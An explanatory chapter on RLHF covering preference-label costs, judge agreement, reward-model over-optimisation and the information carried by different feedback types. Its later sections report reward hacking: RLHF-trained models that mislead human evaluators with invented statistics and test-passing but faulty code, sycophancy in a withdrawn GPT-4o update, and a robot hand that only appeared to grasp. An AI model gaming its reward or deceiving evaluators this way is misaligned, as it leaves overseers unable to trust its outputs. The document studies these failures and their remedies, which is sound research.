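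In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run would require about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computation. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for two-second clips, but comparing summaries took much longer. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of judging, and even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison. The comparisons were slow partly because judges had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post.

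The balance changes for expert work. If each judgement takes half an hour, as in the earlier example of research plans, 5,500 judgements would take 2,750 hours and cost about $137,500 at an assumed $50 an hour. Even at Lambert's 2026 prices for ordinary preference data, the 162,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' project would cost between $162,000 and more than $1.6 million.

### How often judges agree

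The three language-model projects recruited and supervised their judges differently.

| Project | Judges | Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, OpenAI, 2020 | freelancers and workers from two labelling services | 64,832 comparisons | 72% between judges; about 73% between judges and researchers |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI, 2022 | about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test | rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts | 73% between judges |
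| Helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic, 2022 | crowd workers from two freelance platforms | 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | about 63% between judges and researchers |

Stiennon and colleagues trained their judges on examples, explained their own choices, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the judges who performed worst. Bai and colleagues chose workers mainly for the quality and variety of their writing and largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. The lower agreement may partly reflect this choice, but conversations also vary more than summaries, and the 63 per cent comes from about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspect these were unusually difficult, because their reward model also did worse on them.

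Agreement of 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices, is consistent with each judge usually picking the answer most judges would pick. If each judge does so independently with a probability of 0.83, two judges agree with a probability of 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match a single judge only 83 per cent of the time, so part of a reward model's apparent error would be noise in the judgements used to test it.

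The same assumption predicts that a majority vote of three judges would agree with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. They usually bought only one judgement per pair, because judging a pair again costs as much as judging a new one. Discarding low-confidence judgements made the reward model worse, and leaving out the judges with poor agreement didn't help. A reward model can average out some of the noise across different pairs. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it had learned only from crowd workers' choices.

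Reward models become more accurate only slowly as comparisons are added. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models by about 1.1 percentage points.

Agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. In the summary project, it was about 65 per cent when the least skilled judges compared the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 85 per cent when the most skilled judges compared the easiest pairs. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74 per cent of choices between the original model's answers, but only 67 per cent when the answers came from policies trained with RLHF. As models improve, judges therefore have to compare answers that are closer in quality. These figures date from 2020 to 2022, and today's answers are probably harder to rank unless the judges have more expertise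 or more time.

### Why judges disagree

Judges may disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. These causes call for different remedies, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them. Judges who all want the same thing but make a mistake 17 per cent of the time agree as often as judges who never make mistakes but divide 83 to 17 over what they want.

Human judges make mistakes, some of them easy to check. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which one click would have shown. The researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. Collecting more judgements per pair corrects careless slips, but not errors that most judges share, such as trusting a plausible link. To avoid shared errors, judges need more time, better tools or more knowledge. Stiennon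 and colleagues found that researchers agreed 73 per cent of the time when working alone, but about 95 per cent after discussing the pairs. Some of the increase may come from people giving way to a colleague, but it suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had missed a detail or because they had understood the task differently.

Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model exaggerated its judges' preference for longer summaries. When people made small edits that improved a summary, the reward model scored the improved version higher 83 per cent of the time, and other people preferred it 84 per cent of the time. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the figures were 63 per cent for the reward model and 76 per cent for people. Some of the judges' preference for length is sensible, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that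 length explains about a third of their summarisation model's advantage over imitation, and that judges would still prefer its summaries to the users' own about 65 per cent of the time if length were equal. Lambert still counts length among raters' biases in 2026.

Other disagreements remain no matter how carefully people judge. Suppose 60 per cent of judges want short answers to medical questions and 40 per cent want detailed ones. The reward model learns to score short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the policy towards short answers for everyone. Collecting more judgements makes the estimate of this gap more precise, but the minority still gets answers it doesn't want.

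Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the judgements of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Each comparison usually went to just one contractor, so the researchers couldn't see where others would have disagreed. In a test on five groups of contractors, the reward model correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by groups it had learned from and 69.6 per cent of choices by a group it hadn't. The small difference suggests that the contractors shared most of their preferences. But the same companies had recruited all of them, so the test gives little evidence about people in general. Ouyang and colleagues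 suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, since no single model can satisfy everyone.

The instructions may also leave judges to decide how to weigh one quality against another. Stiennon and colleagues asked judges to consider a summary's essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in that order of importance, but gave no fixed rule for balancing them. In one of their examples, a woman fears that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble organising her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other accurately reports the fear of crying but leaves out the rest. Four judges preferred the first summary and three the second. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it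 isn't typical, but neither side made an obvious mistake. Resolving the disagreement requires deciding whether accuracy outweighs coverage, and collecting more judgements would only measure which one judges favour without a rule.

Instructions to contractors can also have side effects. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

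### Helpfulness against harmlessness

When a user asks for help with something dangerous, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one, so judges need to know which quality to put first. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they hadn't yet worked out when a model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

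Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained mainly on helpfulness judgements had learned to favour the fuller answer, which is usually the wrong choice when someone asks for help with a robbery.

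Training on both sets solved much of this problem, especially for large reward models, which could learn to favour both helping with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones. But some early policies trained this way recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. A simple refusal gets a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas being helpful takes skill, so the policies went too far on harmlessness before they learned to be useful.

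Workers had always chosen the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from it, so the data also contained few examples of a good response to a user who keeps pressing for something dangerous. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, as a hostage negotiator might. They partly corrected the balance by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they recommend that other developers have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. This method also needs careful instructions, because in early trials some workers became confused when asked to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful answer, and they recorded the wrong choice.

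## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

Developers test a reward model on ordinary pairs of answers, but then train a policy to produce the answers with the highest predicted reward. Some of those answers are good, while others score highly because the reward model overrates them. As training raises the predicted reward further, the policy produces more of these overrated answers. Over-optimisation begins when the predicted reward keeps rising but the answers get worse.

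Random errors alone wouldn't have this effect. Suppose that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same spread. Such a reward model ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly, much like the real ones in the previous section. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with a given score:

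expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so training improves the answers, but by less than the scores rise.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer was always better in the pairs the judges compared, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers longer than any the judges saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping. Testing the reward model on the original answers can't reveal this error. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers now distinguish a reward model's accuracy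 on fixed pairs of answers from the performance of the policy it trains.

### Measuring the effect with an artificial judge

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall takes many judgements. To avoid paying people for them, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer it scored higher counted as better by definition. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

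One way of optimising was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the selected answers still follow a different distribution from the policy's usual ones. Their KL divergence from it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gold judge's average score R:

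best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting policy, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold judge's scores. The constants α and β depend on the reward model: α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The peak is therefore R = α²/(4β) = 1, at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking from about 147 answers.

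| Answers to pick from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, picking from 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking from four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. This is much better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to all the results afterwards.

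For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n before quality peaked, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows what happened to single answers in the experiment. Given ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 for the first pick to 0.90 for the second, while the gold judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, the reward model picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are much noisier than the average curve, and the gold judge is evidently unreliable on riddles too.

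Larger reward models reached higher peaks, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss from 0.693, the level of random guessing, to 0.686. Four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. In pre-training, by contrast, a second pass over the same text helps nearly as much as new text.

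A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its initial answers were better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### What later work confirmed and changed

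The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and a judge whose labels were always consistent. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall with open models, including when they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

Methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't stop the over-optimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that quality can begin to decline before the first pass through the preference data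 is complete.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the highest achievable quality grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory puts this upper limit on the gain over the starting policy:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve improves only as fast as √(2 log m). Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

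To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, and all the comparisons were between that policy's answers. The results therefore show the value of more labels of the same kind, but not the value of fresh labels for a changing policy.

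### When the judge is wrong

The gold judge is right by definition, so these experiments measure only the reward model's errors in predicting its scores. Human judges also make mistakes, so even a perfect predictor of human approval would give a high reward to a wrong answer that looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an early case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

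Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using human evaluators and two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.

The researchers used PPO to train the models on approximations of human judgement. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people often check programs with a few simple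 tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

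| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct than before. After the models were trained on verdicts about arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

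The models also invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence included persuasive statistics, and the arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, yet its evaluator easily found the fault.

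Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the answers improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

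The programming result is the weakest because it comes from ten students and its reward was a fixed rule, which makes it similar to gaming unit tests. The reading results come from ordinary reward models trained on human judgements, but the experiment used models of only 7 billion parameters and evaluators with little time. It doesn't establish how often experts with hours to spare would accept a strong model's mistakes.

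### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises research on existing preference data which found that people are more likely to choose answers that match a user's views. Training on such choices can make a model agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how bias passes from the comparisons into the learned reward and then into the policy. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than those that don't.

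A small bias in human judgements can become a large bias in the trained model. Suppose that judges prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that doesn't 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and that the starting model agrees with such users 30 per cent of the time. The best policy under the KL-penalised reward multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.05, that is e⁴, or about 55, so the model ends up agreeing 96 per cent of the time. This assumes that the answers differ in no other way that affects the reward. The bias grows even though the reward model in this example predicts the judges perfectly.

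In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

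According to OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward to confirm the cause.

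The checks before release failed too. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had been used in the training reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

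### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep the policy close to where it started. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. Developers also have to choose the penalty's strength, β. Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation of a single reward model with the penalty alone, and this noticeably reduced the final quality.

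Coste and colleagues got better results with an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Suppose the five models score an answer at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0. The average is 2.6, so one model's large error can still lead the policy to favour the answer. They instead used either the lowest score, 1.9, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For example, subtracting half the variance gives 1.88.

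With best-of-n, both methods prevented over-optimisation. Final quality was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of them were wrong. With PPO, the ensemble also needed a KL penalty, but a β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality. Ensembles need extra computation but no more human labels.

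Ensembles of reward models can't correct an error that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pre-training runs, but that even these left some errors for the policy to exploit. If human judges consistently fall for invented statistics, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to score answers containing them too highly.

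Fresh labels address the change in the policy directly, and Ye and Benton also update their reward model repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of training, each with a new reward model:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula assumes that each round is as productive as the first, so it predicts that four rounds would put the peak four times as far from the starting policy and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

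Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and an artificial judge, which labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. This held even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. Keeping all the earlier comparisons gave the best results. For most methods, though, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

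Each round worked best when training restarted from the original policy. A policy that had been optimised too far often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model. New human judgements should therefore arrive before this happens, which is difficult if they take weeks to deliver.

None of these methods corrects the judge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction for one known bias. Among the policies that agree with users no more than the starting model did, it chooses the one closest to the normally trained policy. Developers must know about the bias and be able to measure it, and they would need a different correction for convincing but invented evidence.

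Over-optimisation therefore makes human judgement a recurring cost, because people have to label new outputs as the policy changes. At $1 per comparison, four rounds, each as large as Stiennon and colleagues' set, would cost about $260,000 for a single model. The later judgements may also take more work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they spent at least as long on them, so equally accurate labels would probably have required more time or better tools for each answer.

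## How much information each kind of feedback carries

We can compare the information in a Go result, a token of text, a passed test and a judge's choice by measuring each in bits. If a model gives an event a probability of p and the event happens, the event carries −log₂ p bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten.

### The right answer compared with pass or fail

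Suppose that a question has a one-token answer, and that a model gives the right token a probability of p. In pre-training, the text reveals the right token, which carries −log₂ p bits. In reinforcement learning, the model picks a token itself and finds out only whether it was right, so p is also its pass rate. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). The average is the entropy of p:

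H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The ceilings in this table come from applying the two formulas to three pass rates, not from measuring any model.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right token | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

The top row roughly describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of guessing the correct token at least once. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a pass carries 6.64 bits, but each of the many fails carries only 0.014 bits. GRPO can't use even that small amount when every attempt in a group fails, which happens in 92 per cent of groups of eight at this pass rate.

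Averaged over every token that might be right, seeing the right token carries at least as much information as guessing and learning pass or fail, because it also settles whether the guess was right. If a model correctly gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right one carries 1.49 bits on average, while guessing and learning pass or fail carries 0.91. The formulas seem to favour pass or fail above 50 per cent because they cover different cases. At 90 per cent, they give 0.47 bits for pass or fail and 0.15 for seeing the token, but the 0.15 covers only the cases in which the expected token was right, while the 0.47 also covers those in which it was wrong.

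A pass-or-fail result carries the most information when the pass rate is 50 per cent. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that, in a group of eight answers, each result carries 1.00 bit if four pass, 0.81 if two or six pass, and 0.54 if one or seven pass. Self-play in Go stays near the maximum without any adjustment, since two equally strong sides each win about half their games.

For a whole group of attempts, these figures can overstate what the model learns about the right answer. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs, considers questions with exactly one right final answer. Eight attempts give at most eight different answers, so the checker can return at most nine patterns of results: one for each answer that might be right, and one in which all are wrong. Nine patterns carry at most log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits instead of eight. If four attempts agree and the other four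 all differ, there are five different answers and six possible patterns, which carry at most 2.58 bits.

The post also counts the information in a correct worked solution. If a person writes out a solution that the model would find only once in 1,000 attempts, it carries up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. To find a correct solution itself, the model would need 1,000 attempts on average, and each would carry only about 0.01 bits.

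### A judge who is sometimes wrong

A preference judgement also has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, and errors reduce this. If two answers are equally likely to be better by the intended standard, and a judge picks the better one 75 per cent of the time, the choice carries 1 − H(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about which answer is better. This figure assumes an idealised judge who errs at random and was not measured on real judges.

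The information in a comparison depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time conveys 0.53 bits per comparison, nearly three times the 0.19 bits from one who is right 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers 63 per cent of the time, which gives only 0.05 bits if the researchers' choices count as the standard. A comparison also carries less information when one answer is already likely to be better. If that likelihood is 90 per cent, the 75 per cent judge adds just 0.07 bits.

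Getting one bit from such a judge therefore takes at least five or six balanced comparisons, which cost over $5 at $1 each. Each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers cost about 4 cents to write, check and learn from. At a pass rate of 25 per cent, each answer carried up to 0.81 bits, so one bit cost at least about 5 cents.

### Information per unit of computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The information that training receives for each one depends on two things:

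bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pre-training and a whole rollout in reinforcement learning. Each token of a rollout takes at least as much computation as a token of existing text, so a 10,000-token answer takes at least as much as 10,000 pre-training samples. A pass-or-fail reward for that answer carries at most one bit of information, and far less if the model nearly always fails.

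Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated the gap in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. The preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

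For reinforcement learning on hard problems, he assumes answers of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on AIME problems. That gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that one attempt takes a million output tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. On these estimates, pre-training provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on the hard problems, and 3 million times as much as on the software tasks.

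Three bits per token is a high estimate for pre-training. Ord checks it against GPT-4, assuming that the model has about 10¹² parameters, which take up 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, but a network can't fill all its storage with knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues, cites a finding that networks can hold about 2 bits per parameter. By that measure, GPT-4 could hold only 0.2 bits per token.

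Much of the surprise in a text is also irreducible, meaning that no amount of training can remove it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla a final loss of about 2.8 bits per token, close to Ord's figure of 3. But 2.4 of those bits are irreducible, so further training could remove only about 0.35. Using 0.35 instead of 3 cuts the gap for a 10,000-token answer from 30,000 to 3,500, which is still large.

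Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Information about whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is worth very little. Ord also points out that each attempt gives only 0.08 bits when a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the same as when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

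Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains in maths and programming. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information makes these gains narrow. Training on rewards can greatly improve a model on the tasks developers choose, but improves it little elsewhere. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so each new model used to have abilities that surprised even its developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. DeepMind's Atari programs fit this pattern, because training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

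A shortage of bits could also explain DeepSeek's results, in which training on checkable tasks did little for everyday requests. But the choice of tasks could explain these narrow gains by itself, since the rewards covered mostly maths, code and puzzles, while pre-training text covers nearly every subject. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one model many rewards on a few kinds of task and another model the same number of rewards spread over hundreds of kinds.

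### Go search and scaling slopes

AlphaGo Zero learned from more than the result of each game, which carries at most one bit. It also trained on the search's preferred moves in every position. The progress of Go programs from random play to superhuman strength by reinforcement learning alone may therefore not contradict the estimate. In the worked position with three moves, the KL divergence between the search target and the network's own probabilities was 0.63 bits. If a typical position in a 200-move game were similar, the targets would add about 125 bits per game.

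So reinforcement learning can yield more than one bit per rollout, but the extra bits take computation. At 1,600 simulations per move, the network evaluates up to 320,000 positions per game, which gives about 0.0004 bits per evaluation. This rough figure comes from an invented position, but it is of the same order as Ord's 0.0001 bits per token. AlphaGo Zero could run so many evaluations because its network was tiny compared with today's language models and the rules let it try out moves and take them back.

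Another objection is that a constantly low rate of information can't explain why returns diminish faster in one kind of training than in the other. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same improvement, its curve on a graph of ability against the logarithm of computation would lie four powers of ten further to the right but rise just as steeply. To explain the faster diminishing returns, the information per FLOP has to fall as training goes on.

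Longer answers can cause such a fall. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times the steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against computation is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Halving the slope matters, but a factor of two is much smaller than the factor of a million in the information. Developers could also reduce the effect by limiting the length of answers.

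Models can spend a long time failing most of their attempts at hard tasks. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of computation, a model learning from scratch would spend nearly all its training at pass rates too low to learn from rewards. That inference is less certain than the pass-rate formula, because scaling laws describe loss, not pass rates, and going from 90 to 99 per cent might take as much computation as everything before it.

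### Why a few bits can be enough

Marking a maths answer right or wrong gives the model only one bit of information, but that bit concerns what the developer wants to improve, whereas nearly all the bits in a passage of text concern its subject and wording. If the model is already close to solving such problems, a small amount of this information may be enough.

If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible addition, with 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised training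 on large datasets, however, small additions did worse than full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. So little information can direct an update to billions of parameters because GRPO and other policy-gradient methods only multiply an answer's gradient by its advantage. The training program can compute that gradient before anyone checks the answer, so only the multiplier contains information from the check. Thinking Machines notes that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that also trained the model to predict the consequences of its actions could get far more information from each attempt.

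*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76 to 91 per cent with only 13 trained parameters, which occupy 26 bytes. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83 per cent with the same 13 parameters. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised training reached 84 per cent.

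Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model uses its limited capacity to learn the wording as well as the method. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on many of its own answers to each problem. Features that help appear more often in passing answers, while the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel out.

The training run checked about 90,000 answers, but the 26 bytes can hold only 208 bits, so most of the bits from those checks were either redundant or not needed for the improvement. Morris and colleagues think the model probably already knew the arithmetic, and that the training mainly changed how it answered, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

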